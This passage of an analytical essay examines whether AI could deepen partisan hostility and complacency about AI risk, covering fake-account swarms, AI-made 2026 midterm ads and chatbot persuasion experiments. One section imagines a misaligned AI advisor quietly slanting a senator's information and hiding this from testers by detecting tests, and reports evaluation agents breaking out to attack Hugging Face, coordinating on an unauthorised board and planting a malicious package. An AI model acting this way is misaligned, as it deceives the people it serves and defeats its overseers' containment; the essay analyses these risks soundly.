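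Platforms have mixed incentives to step in. According to Schroeder and colleagues, fake accounts inflate the engagement figures that bring in revenue, and users often can't tell which accounts are fake, so they don't leave in protest. If enough users left in disgust, the platforms would lose money and would probably act, but they would have reason to remove only enough fake accounts to keep users engaged.

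The argument for gradual disempowerment rests on reasoning and historical analogy. Kulveit and colleagues cite the tobacco industry's long effort to shape policy and culture, and states that can ignore their citizens because oil revenue funds them. They propose ways to measure human influence, such as the share of widely consumed content made by people, but they don't show that AI has yet made political camps more hostile.

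The argument also explains hostility between people better than complacency about AI. Selection for attention doesn't inherently favour reassuring messages about AI, and frightening ones probably hold attention better. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that selection might come to favour ideas that benefit AI systems, and they note that some people already want to reduce the stigma against romantic relationships with AI. Such affection could make restrictions on AI unpopular. But unless it influences people more than frightening stories do, I expect unplanned selection to leave Carol and Dana angry with each other and fairly worried about AI.

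### A misaligned AI as the sender

Some people who work on AI safety think that a misaligned AI could persuade officials and voters of things that suit its goals, more by being useful than by being eloquent. A senator might use an AI system to summarise her documents, draft her letters and choose which reports she sees. It is usually right, and when she ignored it over an infrastructure bill, the decision went badly. One month it warns of a hidden trap in the other party's amendment to the AI testing bill. A staff memo, a think-tank paper and many letters from constituents make the same point, but all of them passed through the same system or one like it. She has no particular reason to doubt this warning more than the many surprising but accurate ones before it.

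The system in this story only needs to persuade her occasionally, on a decision that matters, and it doesn't need to convince her of anything absurd. She would have to be on her guard all the time. Voters would face a weaker form of the same persuasion, through assistants and companions they have come to trust.

For this to produce the harm in the claim, four conditions have to hold.

The system must have a goal that human division serves. A system whose goal was to gain computing power or avoid being switched off might well benefit if people couldn't organise, and Bales makes a similar point about attempts to seize power. But stoking hostility is a poor way to achieve this, because a partisan fight draws attention to its subject, and one party could take up AI safety simply because the other had dismissed it. A system aiming to be left alone would probably benefit more if people were calm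 than if they hated each other.

It must also have access to an audience. Chatbots have one, and governments are adopting AI quickly. Developers are unlikely to leave a model's answers unrestricted on the biggest questions, such as whether AI systems are misaligned, but they might restrict them less on duller subjects, such as the motives behind an amendment.

The third condition is consistency across many copies. Copies of one model may lean the same way without communicating, because they all run on the same learned parameters. Consistency is harder across companies, because if one company's assistant distorts the truth, another's might expose it. Whether rival systems would do that, keep quiet or cooperate is an open question.

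Finally, the campaign must go unnoticed. If a model holds a million conversations a day and slants one in a thousand, it slants a thousand a day. But a tester who held 3,000 similar conversations would have about a 95% chance of encountering at least one slanted conversation, since 0.999 to the power of 3,000 is roughly 0.05. The tester would still have to recognise the slant, which could be as slight as a choice of which report to summarise. The calculation also fails if the model can detect tests and doesn't slant its answers during them.

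The best objection is that governments have long relied on human technical advisers, who often exaggerate the threats in their own field and have political biases. People who take the danger seriously reply that a human adviser usually covers one subject for a few officials, who still do most of the thinking. A single AI model could advise hundreds of officials on everything and also supply the evidence they use to check its advice. Both sides could be right about different levels of capability. As long as officials can follow the AI's reasoning, their position is much the same as with a human adviser. That changes if events move so fast that they have to defer to the AI, and "persuasion" is then arguably the wrong word for its influence on them.

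Events in 2026 bear on some of these conditions. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Large numbers of agents can therefore coordinate without being instructed to. Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations, and that one of them had put a malicious package into a public software repository. Strangers could mistake the package for an ordinary one, so planting it was a form of disguise, but keeping up a false identity among voters for months would be much harder.

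Neither case shows a political aim. METR thought the attack on Hugging Face was mainly an attempt to find out how the evaluation's scoring worked. The investigators reconstructed much of what the agents had done, which suggests that coordination on this scale leaves traces, at least on systems that someone can inspect afterwards.

### How a swarm would fake a crowd

An AI swarm is a large set of AI-run accounts that keep separate identities, coordinate and adapt to how people react. Schroeder and colleagues add that it needs little human supervision and can work across several platforms. Older networks of fake accounts mostly repeated one message on a fixed schedule, and investigators caught them by looking for accounts that behaved too similarly. A swarm's accounts could use different slang, post at different hours and disagree about small things.

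An operator who wanted to defeat the AI testing bill might start by mapping who talks to whom and which communities care about technology, jobs or national pride. The swarm would then create fake members for each community. In Carol's local Facebook group, a retired machinist who mostly posts about fishing appears in March and first mentions the bill in June. In Dana's group, a nurse posts about her worries over corporate power. Both accounts have photographs, histories and friends, some of whom are also part of the swarm. When a post about coastal bureaucrats gets more replies than one about lost jobs, the accounts post more like it, and the swarm keeps testing new versions.

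The claim about AI depends on two effects of the swarm. One is what Schroeder and colleagues call "segmented realities", in which each community gets misleading information phrased in its own terms, making agreement between groups harder. The other is a false consensus that appears to cross party lines. They discuss both as general dangers. Together, the two effects would give Carol and Dana different reasons to despise each other, while leaving both with the impression that sensible people everywhere have stopped worrying about AI.

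A fake consensus works because people reasonably treat agreement as evidence. Suppose Dana thinks fears about AI are equally likely to be justified or overblown, and that any one person is 1.2 times as likely to dismiss them if they are overblown as if they are justified. One dismissive opinion should raise her belief that they are overblown from 50% to about 55%. Ten independent ones multiply the odds by about 6.2 (1.2 to the tenth power) and should raise it to 86%. If one operator wrote all ten, they should count for no more than one. But if Dana thinks they are independent, the operator can still move her to 86% without offering a better argument.

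Much of this is still a forecast. The paper describes its account of the harms as "conditional claims" that depend on how platforms, advertisers and the media behave. The table separates events reported in the paper from those expected or feared.

| | Reported | Projected |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | AI-written falsehoods that people rated as more human-like than those by human authors; shifts in deep-seated beliefs in laboratory settings | Appeals that adapt to each community's language and symbols for months or years |
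| Organisation | AI agents that combine memory, planning and communication | One operator running thousands of personas, and millions of small tests of what works |
| Use in politics | Deepfakes (realistic fake video, images or sound) in the 2024 campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States; fabricated news outlets | Faked majorities, separate realities for separate groups, and coordinated harassment |

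The operation that Anthropic caught had some features of a swarm, including lasting identities and a model that determined when the accounts acted. But it had about a hundred accounts, and people sold its services to clients. A swarm of thousands that runs itself would be considerably more advanced.

Harassment might be the easiest way to stop a bill. Thousands of personas could abuse a politician in ways that look spontaneous, and Schroeder and colleagues fear that targets would leave public life before anyone worked out what had happened. A bipartisan bill may depend on a handful of legislators willing to annoy their own side. Driving away three of them would do more damage than slightly shifting the opinions of a great many voters.

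A swarm could also succeed by being exposed. The paper suggests that some operators may welcome this, because it leads people to doubt everyone. If Dana learns that many of the Republicans she reads online are fake, she may assume that the real Republicans who support the testing law are fake too. In Weingast's game, each group resists only if it expects the other to resist. Carol could be willing to act with Dana but have no way to show it.

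Some trends could work against such a campaign. Schroeder and colleagues mention growing scepticism about unverified content, a move towards smaller communities and renewed interest in accountable journalism. A swarm would reach fewer people in a private group whose members know one another. But private groups tend to contain fewer people who vote differently, so they may protect Carol from fake Republicans while also cutting her off from Democrats.

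### AI-made advertising in the 2026 midterms

Campaign advertising is much easier to observe than a swarm, because someone has to pay to show it. The Wesleyan Media Project, an academic group that tracks American political advertising, counted ads that campaigns and outside groups made or enhanced with AI during the 2026 midterm elections. It found the ads through news coverage, AI disclaimers and its own monitoring for signs of AI, and it describes its totals as undercounts.

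| Date of the count | Ads found | Spending on them | Republican share |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 33 | At least $19.7 million | Not given |
| Early September | At least 164 | Just under $80 million | About 80% of ads, 83% of spending |
| To 11 October | 220 | Over $137 million | 81% of ads, 88% of spending |
| After the election | Not given | At least $187 million | Over 90% of spending |

The May and September totals come from the Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) and *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). Three of the project's researchers gave the September party shares in an article that Salon (2026) republished. For October, the number of ads comes from NDTV's *AI-Generated Political Ads Flood US Midterms, Raising Deepfake Concerns* (2026), and the closing date and the Republican share of spending come from IBTimes UK's *$137M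 AI Ad Deluge Hits US Midterms* (2026).

NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) puts spending on AI-generated ads at $187 million, with over 90% of it supporting Republicans. Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026) gives the same total but attributes 90% of the ads, rather than of the spending, to Republican-affiliated groups. Both sources therefore place most of the activity on the Republican side. Both also report a huge increase from the 2024 cycle, when the project found less than $50,000 of such spending.

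The sums measure what sponsors spent on ads that involved AI, including some in which AI only touched up the pictures. By late May the project had found $19.7 million of spending on these ads, while congressional and gubernatorial campaigns had spent just under $2 billion on all advertising, so AI's known share was around 1%.

Lower cost explains at least part of the appeal of AI-made ads. Fred Davis, who makes campaign ads, estimated that a scene that once cost $2 million to film could now cost $200,000, according to IBTimes UK. Speed is also part of the appeal. The group Citizens for Sanity posted six AI-made ads within several days mocking James Talarico, the Democratic U.S. Senate candidate in Texas, PolitiFact reported.

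Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns* (2026) found in June that campaigns used AI almost exclusively to attack opponents. One ad showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Muslim Democrat running for the Senate in Michigan, laughing over a board game with cards that read "Death to America" and "Celebrate 9/11". It carried an AI disclaimer, but only 27% of the ads in the October count did. State disclaimer laws seem to have made little difference. Research described in Salon found disclaimers on 29% of ads in states with such laws and 32% in states without, though some of the ads were not covered by their state's law.

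One of these ads attacked cooperation between the parties. Ken Paxton, who was challenging Senator John Cornyn for the Republican nomination in Texas, shared a video of Cornyn dancing with Jasmine Crockett, a Democratic congresswoman, and accused him of "selling us out". The Texas Tribune's *Here's how candidates are using AI in their political ads* (2026) quotes Crockett's campaign complaining that the ad attacked her for bipartisanship and ignored substance. In Park and Tegmark's terms, the ad raises *c*, the cost of joining a coalition. Even if it doesn't sway voters, a senator who sees it may hesitate to sponsor anything with the other party. Paxton won the primary, but nobody has shown that the ad helped him.

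Nobody has published a measured effect of these ads on the midterm vote, either. Strategists told NHPR that the ads had not been pivotal, and one Democratic strategist thought many were too absurd to work. Many of the Republicans the ads supported lost, but this is weak evidence that the ads failed. A candidate who lost by six points might have lost by seven without them, and campaigns may spend most where they are already in trouble. To measure the effect, researchers would need to compare similar voters who did and didn't see the ads, preferably choosing at random who saw them.

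Researchers at New York University think AI-made ads are probably better at mobilising supporters and raising money than at changing people's choice of candidate, NDTV reports. If they are right, an ad could leave Republicans angrier without winning over a single Democrat. In The Straits Times' *AI political ads warp reality ahead of US midterms*, Scott Babwah Brennen, who directs the university's Center on Technology Policy, told AFP that AI-made attacks could also harm the sponsor's reputation as the public turns against AI. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, in the same article, is more worried that people will start dismissing real footage as fake than that they will believe the fakes.

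The ads only partly support the claim about AI risk. They show that American political groups will use AI for hostile messages on a large scale once it is cheap enough, but most came from one party, and they were about candidates. They may even have reduced complacency. In a survey that NHPR cites, about 61% of Americans were concerned that misleading deepfakes had affected the election, including 66% of Republicans and 58% of Democrats. Talarico, who beat Paxton in November, had begun ending his own ads with "Made by humans, not A.I."

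## How far AI can change political views and actions

Persuasion experiments have the random comparison that the midterm ads lack. Most take place in paid online surveys. Participants first rate how much they agree with a political statement, from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigns each person to a chatbot that argues for one side or to a comparison group, which might chat with a bot about recycling. Everyone rates the statement again, and sometimes the researchers ask again weeks later. Because assignment is random, the groups should be alike in every other respect, so the persuasive chatbot probably caused any sizeable gap between their final ratings.

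Suppose both groups rate the statement that AI companies should have to test powerful systems before releasing them, and both average 60 at the start. Afterwards, the people who heard the case against testing average 49, and the people who talked about recycling average 58. Ratings fell by 11 points in the first group and by 2 in the second, which nobody had tried to persuade, so the persuasion effect is 9 percentage points.

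An effect of 9 points on this scale is an average, so it doesn't mean that 9% of people changed sides. Everyone might have moved by 9 points, or 18% of people might have moved by 50 while the rest didn't move. Other experiments report the increase in the share of people who support a policy. The two measures can give very different results for the same bot, because someone who goes from 48 to 52 has moved only 4 points on the scale but now counts as a supporter.

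### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments. The researchers collected 76,977 responses from UK adults, using 19 language models and 707 political issues. They instructed each persuasive bot to argue for a particular position, and varied one feature of the bots at a time. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

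| Change | Gain in persuasion (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in a model's initial training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one, thought to be equal in size | 3.5 |
| Choosing the most promising of at least 12 draft replies, in open models | 2.3 |
| The same method in commercial models | 0.6 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, compared with a basic instruction to persuade | 2.3 |
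| Giving the model information about the person | 0.4 |
| A conversation with GPT-4o instead of a 200-word message from it | 2.9 |

The two versions of GPT-4o differed in their post-training, the stage when a developer shapes how a model behaves after it has learned language. That difference had a larger effect than the 3.2 points the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power. They also trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict which of several draft replies would shift a person's opinion most. With this model choosing its replies, a small open model became at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. A faction that wanted to write to Carol and Dana would therefore not need a leading company's best model or its permission.

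The small gain from personal information is more surprising, given how much people worry about tailored propaganda. The bots knew each participant's starting opinion and the reasons for it, and in some versions also the person's age, party and other details, but none of the methods added more than a point. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. They found no clear advantage for interactive messages either, which conflicts with the last row of the table, but the experiments in *Science* were much larger and so better able to detect a gain of three points.

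Written messages can also persuade people on their own. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 4,829 people in which AI-written text changed attitudes, even on polarised policies such as a ban on assault weapons.

Telling the bot to use facts was the most persuasive of the eight instructions that Hackenburg and colleagues tested, with an average effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a bot told only to be as persuasive as it could. Appealing to the listener's moral values did worse than this basic instruction, as did deep canvassing, in which the persuader asks about people's experiences and listens without judging them. Across the instructions, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

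The extra claims were less reliable. An automated checker, which agreed well with professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of all claims as accurate. But it rated only 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims as accurate when the model was told to use facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. David Rand, a senior author of the work, said in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* that a bot which runs out of accurate evidence "has to start grasping at straws".

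When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. This suggests that the falsehoods are a by-product and do little to persuade people. Still, someone who wanted only to win would have little reason to care about accuracy. The researchers estimated that a bot combining the best settings would move people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points if they disagreed at the start. It would make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, roughly seven of them inaccurate. The average bot in the experiments made fewer than six, about one of them inaccurate.

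### Elections and campaign ads

Opinions about presidential candidates are harder to move. In a December 2025 *Nature* paper, Lin and colleagues had chatbots argue for one candidate or the other in three national elections. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), 2,306 Americans took part before the 2024 election, knowing the AI would try to persuade them. Waldron (2026) reports in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* that a bot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while one supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. The 3.9-point shift is about four times the effect researchers had measured for ordinary ads in 2016 and 2020.

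The effects were much larger elsewhere. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, bots moved opposing voters by about 10 points. Scientific American notes that the largest shift was among some 500 people who discussed a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelics. Part of the reason may be that Americans had heard so much about Trump and Harris that a few more facts made little difference, whereas most people had never thought hard about psychedelics. This can't fully explain the difference, since Canadians and Poles had presumably heard a good deal about their own candidates. But a bill on AI testing is probably more like the ballot measure than a presidential race, at least until it becomes widely known.

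The bots became far less persuasive when Lin and colleagues stopped them from using facts. The bots for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, even though every bot had instructions to stick to the facts.

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared chatbots directly with campaign advertising. They tested seven models on 19,145 people and measured the share who supported a policy, so their figures cannot be compared with the shifts on a 0 to 100 scale. In August 2025 they asked Americans whether illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. A chatbot arguing in favour raised support by 20.3 percentage points, and a video ad of 30 to 60 seconds raised it by 13.5.

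The second comparison, on raising the minimum wage, is weaker because a technical fault replaced the video with a blank page. The researchers had to use a result from an earlier experiment and adjust it for differences between the samples. On that basis, the ad's effect was 5.9 points and the chatbots' was 13.6. In both comparisons, part of the chatbots' advantage may come from holding people's attention for longer than the ad did. The typical conversation included more than 600 words from the chatbot.

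In a second experiment that November, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest effect, at 18.7 points, and Grok 4 the smallest, at 11.8. Nearly every model argued whichever side the researchers assigned it. The researchers noted one refusal in thousands of conversations, when Claude discussed both sides instead.

### Debaters, canvassers and the number of claims

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 18,978 conversations, that tested whether chatbots are more persuasive than skilled people. The experiments included debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The people they tried to persuade did not know whether they were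 talking to a person or a machine.

| Persuader | Preparation | Effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | Received the issues a week ahead; about 10,000 career conversations each | 6.9 |
| Best performers in an online persuasion tournament | 13 tournament conversations | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | Chose and researched the issues | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | Eight hours with a tool that showed what the AI would have said | 9.7 |
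| AI | Told to provide information | About 13 |

The debaters' improvement after coaching was small enough that it could have been due to chance. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments did better than the AI's average after the researchers accounted for chance.

Debaters typically took 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers then held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims it made in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were.

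The proposed mechanism is that a chatbot persuades people by making many relevant claims, faster than any person could type them. The claims need not be true, since the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Participants also seemed largely unable to tell which bots were misleading them, as their sense that a bot had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were inaccurate.

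Why numbers should matter is less clear, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave three explanations open. Each claim might add a little. A long list might simply look like a strong case. Or different people might respond to different arguments, so that a bot with more of them is more likely to hit on the right one. If each claim had a 3% chance of being the one that persuades Dana, 12 claims would have a 31% chance of including it and 37 claims a 68% chance. (The 3% is only an illustration.)

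The evidence for this mechanism is mixed. Slowing the AI changed the length and speed of its messages as well as the number of claims, so the test cannot isolate the effect of the claims, though the number of claims did predict persuasion better than word count. Chen and colleagues told their models to use information, the same instruction that had worked so well in the *Science* experiments, and found no overall benefit. The instruction seemed to help Claude, but it cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0. They also found that conversations with more sources and numbers were not associated with larger changes of opinion.

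Successful persuasion was associated with a call to action, such as a suggestion to ring a state representative. The call to action may be more a sign of success than a cause of it, because a bot is more likely to suggest a phone call to someone who is already persuaded. I think the evidence that information matters is good, but the idea that more claims always persuade better looks too simple.

The format of the contest also favoured the AI. Canvassers usually persuade people by talking, but here they had to type. The software prevented everyone from pasting in prepared text, and it stopped the human persuaders from typing while they waited for a reply. They were also strangers to the people they were trying to convince. Someone's sister or union representative might persuade them much more effectively than a debating champion.

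### From opinions to actions

A bill needs people to act for it, such as by writing to a senator, and changing their views may not be enough. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured both views and actions in two experiments, with 17,950 responses from 14,779 people in the UK. Each participant talked to a bot about a real petition, on a subject such as nuclear disarmament or the welfare of pigs, and could then sign it with a name and email address. Talking to a persuasive bot instead of a neutral one raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first experiment, it also raised donations to the organisation behind the petition by about 8 pence on average.

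How much a version of the bot changed opinions had little relation to how many signatures it collected. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Giving facts about the issue was among the best strategies at changing opinions and the worst at producing signatures. It still raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for the best strategy, which let the bot combine all the others.

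The correlations compare versions of a bot, so they don't show that a person who changes her mind is no more likely to sign. They also rest on very few data points. A standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.5 to 0.6 for the first correlation and −0.6 to 0.8 for the second, so a moderate relationship could easily exist. The experiments do show that nobody can safely predict a bot's effect on behaviour from its effect on opinions.

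Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing increased mostly among those who already supported it. A company that wanted to stop the AI testing bill might therefore achieve more by rousing people who already disliked regulation than by changing Dana's mind.

As with the petitions, the AI changed what people did in the donation contest, which was part of the comparison with human experts. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Hackenburg and colleagues tested the AI against 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

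All these actions were small and immediate. The petition appeared on the screen as soon as the conversation ended, and the donated pound was money the participant had only just received. Writing to a senator three weeks later is a bigger demand. More importantly for the claim about AI risk, the bots were meant to make people act, whereas the letters to Carol and Dana are meant to leave them indifferent. Doing nothing takes no effort, so it may be easier to bring about, but these experiments didn't measure that.

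### From a survey to an electorate

Most of the effect of a conversation fades. In the *Science* experiments, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) puts the figure at about a third for the American election experiment. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues had 2,782 of the people who had discussed policy with the AI or with human experts rate the issues again, typically after about ten months. The AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human experts' from 7.3 to a level too small to detect. Unlike the main experiments, this follow-up was not preregistered. The AI's effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

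A campaign also has to get people to talk to its bot in the first place. The participants in these experiments were earning money for their time. In *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, Ben Tappin argues that the effect of digital content on a whole population depends on how many people see it as well as on how strongly it affects each one. As a formula,

$\text{people moved} = \text{voters} \times \text{reach} \times \text{effect} \times \text{share of the effect remaining}$

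Imagine a campaign against the AI testing bill in a state with 4 million voters. The calculation needs five assumptions:

- Each person reached has one conversation with the bot, and nobody else is campaigning.
- The bot reaches 2% of voters, or 80,000 people. This is a guess.
- The conversation moves 15 people in every hundred from supporting the bill to not supporting it, which is about the average for the four newer models that Chen and colleagues tested.
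- 40% of the effect remains after a month and 15% after ten months, roughly as in the follow-ups. Those studies used ratings, so this assumes that changes of side fade at the same rate.
- The effect outside a survey is as large as the effect inside one, which is generous to the bot.

| Reach | Moved at once | After one month | After ten months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of voters | 12,000 (0.3%) | 4,800 (0.12%) | 1,800 (0.05%) |
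| 30% of voters | 180,000 (4.5%) | 72,000 (1.8%) | 27,000 (0.7%) |

At 2%, the campaign could decide a very close referendum the following day, but its effect would hardly show up in a poll a month later. A bill can take a year to pass a legislature, so the campaign would have to keep talking to people. We don't yet know whether repeated conversations would have a cumulative effect or become less persuasive.

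The first row also shows why reach may matter more than persuasive skill. A video ad with an effect of 6 points, well under half of the bot's, would move four times as many people at once (48,000) if it reached 20% of voters.

A campaign's own chatbot seems unlikely to reach 30% of voters, but a popular assistant might. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. If one of these assistants slanted its answers about the bill, the effect per person would probably be much weaker than that of a bot making an all-out case. But even a 3-point effect at 30% reach would move 36,000 people, three times as many as the dedicated bot at 2% reach. This matters for the claim because the bill would regulate the companies that run these assistants.

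The assumption about effects outside surveys is probably the weakest. Someone who chooses to discuss an AI bill with a campaign's bot is likely to have views on the subject already, and can close the window at any time. Advertising gives some idea of how much smaller the effects might be outside surveys. Vargiu and Nai estimate that real political ads change people's choice of candidate by less than one percentage point, whereas ads in the survey experiments moved opinion on policies by 6 to 13 points. Much of that gap must come from the difference between candidates and policies, but some of it probably comes from the difference between surveys and real campaigns.

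An earlier study, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla, Le et al., 2025), included the cost of reaching people. In its simulations, persuading one voter cost $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with traditional campaign methods. At those prices, persuading the 12,000 people in the example would cost about $600,000 to $900,000, a small fraction of the $187 million that sponsors spent on AI-made ads in the midterms. However, the study concluded that persuasive chatbots were unlikely to pose a substantial threat to democracy yet, because it is difficult to expose large numbers of people to them. The study also predates the models that beat campaign ads.

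Finally, the bot in the example has no opponents. If supporters of the bill had an equally good bot and reached as many people, the two campaigns would roughly cancel out. If they reached half as many, the net effect would be about half the figures in the table. The outcome would then depend on which side could afford more conversations, or on whether the companies that own the best models let both sides use them.

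### Whether the two messages would work as well

Most of these experiments concerned policies, candidates and charities. The message that AI is harmless is fairly similar to a policy argument, and a chatbot would have plenty of material to support it. It could tell Dana about medical uses of AI, past predictions of disaster that did not come true, and the millions of people who use chatbots every day without harm. All of this could be true, but Rand points out in Waldron's article that an argument built on accurate claims can still mislead by leaving things out. Dana might end up better informed about AI and still underestimate the danger.

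The results on people's starting opinions also favour this message. Bots change minds most among people who disagree with them, and anyone worried about AI starts out disagreeing with this message. In the American election experiment, people who knew less about politics were the easiest to persuade, and few voters know much about how companies test AI systems. The advantage would shrink if the bill became well known or each party took a firm position on it.

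The message that the other side is wicked concerns feelings about a group, which the experiments described here did not measure. Chen and colleagues say the effect of chatbots on polarisation still needs its own tests. A sender could fill a conversation with claims about what Democrats have done to towns like Carol's, but the bot would be reinforcing a dislike she already has. When Lin and colleagues' bots praised a candidate whom the participant already preferred, they strengthened the preference only slightly.

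A bot's message could still do harm even if it barely changed Carol's rating of Democrats. In the petition experiments, behaviour changed most among people who already agreed. If hostility works similarly, the message might make Carol more likely to complain when her senator works with a Democrat. This inference is based on petitions about trees and child poverty, and it may not hold for anger at a political party.

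Competition between persuaders would also affect the two messages differently. A campaign that told voters about the dangers of AI could offset one that told them there were none. But a bot telling Dana that Republicans are wicked would not offset one telling Carol the same about Democrats. If both worked, each woman would dislike the other's party more.

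## How feeds and chatbots affect hostility between political camps

Most experiments on whether messages make people dislike the other party have used social media feeds instead of chatbots. Feeds use software to predict what each user will react to, but people wrote most of the posts in these experiments. The results show how much people's feelings change when they read more or fewer hostile posts, so they still give some idea of what AI-written attacks could do to Carol and Dana.

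### How a feed comes to favour attacks

A ranking algorithm can promote hostility without targeting it. It collects the posts a user could see, scores each by how it predicts she will react, and puts the highest-scoring posts at the top. In April 2023 Twitter (now X) predicted ten kinds of reaction, including replying, reposting and spending at least two minutes on a tweet (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025, *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*).

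Suppose a feed gives a post 1 point for a like, 5 for a repost and 10 for a reply, multiplies each by the probability that the user will respond that way, and adds the results. (All numbers here are invented.) A calm explanation of the AI testing bill has a 5% chance of a like from Dana, a 0.5% chance of a repost and a 0.2% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.095. A post calling Democrats traitors for supporting the bill has a 4% chance of a like, 1.5% of a repost and 2% of a reply, so it scores 0.315. Dana is less likely to like the attack, but it ranks far higher, mainly because she is more likely to reply to it.

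If a user replies to a post, even to call its author a fool, the software records a success and scores similar posts higher next time. Writers can see which of their posts spread, and some will write more posts like them.

Milli and colleagues tested whether Twitter's algorithm favoured such posts. In February 2023 they recruited 806 users and collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each of them, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. The second set served as a baseline, because people who follow angry accounts will see angry tweets under any system. Participants then rated all the tweets, mixed together in random order.

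The tweets the algorithm chose contained more animosity towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely values spread around their average. This shift is small, enough to move a tweet from the middle of a bell-shaped scale to about the 59th percentile. Among political tweets, the difference in authors' expressed anger was larger, at 0.75 standard deviations. After reading the algorithm's choices, readers felt worse about the other side, by 0.17 standard deviations, and slightly better about their own.

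People also said they preferred the political tweets in the chronological feed to those the algorithm chose. When Milli and colleagues re-sorted each person's roughly twenty tweets by what that person said they wanted, overall animosity fell, mostly because attacks on the reader's own side disappeared. Attacks on the other side remained about as common.

It is less clear that hostility itself attracts reactions. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) found in an exploratory analysis of X users in 2024 that political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. However, a field experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found that toxic content increased engagement. The platform and its algorithm changed between these studies,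 so both findings could be correct.

### What opponents look like in a feed

Ranking can also mislead people about their opponents without showing them anything false. Suppose Dana's feed draws on a pool of Republican posts, 10% of which attack Democrats, and is three times as likely to show her an attack as any other post. Attacks then make up 25% of the Republican posts she sees. If she takes her feed as a fair sample, she will think Republican posts attack Democrats two and a half times as often as they do.

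Republicans' posts online are already a poor guide to Republicans in general, because people with clear political leanings write more. In *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) found that people with no measurable slant made up 59.4% of authors on r/politics, Reddit's largest political forum, but wrote only 17.9% of the comments. Some of them may have looked neutral only because they wrote too little to reveal a slant, but a reader would still get most of her impressions from people with a measurable slant.

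Dana may also see little that Republicans write. Conservative posts made up 5.4% of the political content in Democrats' chronological feeds and 9.3% in their algorithmic ones, according to *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026). She would then learn about Republicans largely from their opponents, who have an incentive to share the worst examples.

Believing that opponents are fanatics could damage a joint response more than dislike alone would, because people won't count on fanatics to do their part. Milli and colleagues cite a theory by Brady and colleagues that ranking posts by engagement exploits people's bias towards moral and emotional material, and so causes misperception and conflict. But Milli and colleagues' own audit measured how people felt about their opponents, not whether their beliefs about them were accurate.

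### Turning hostile posts up and down

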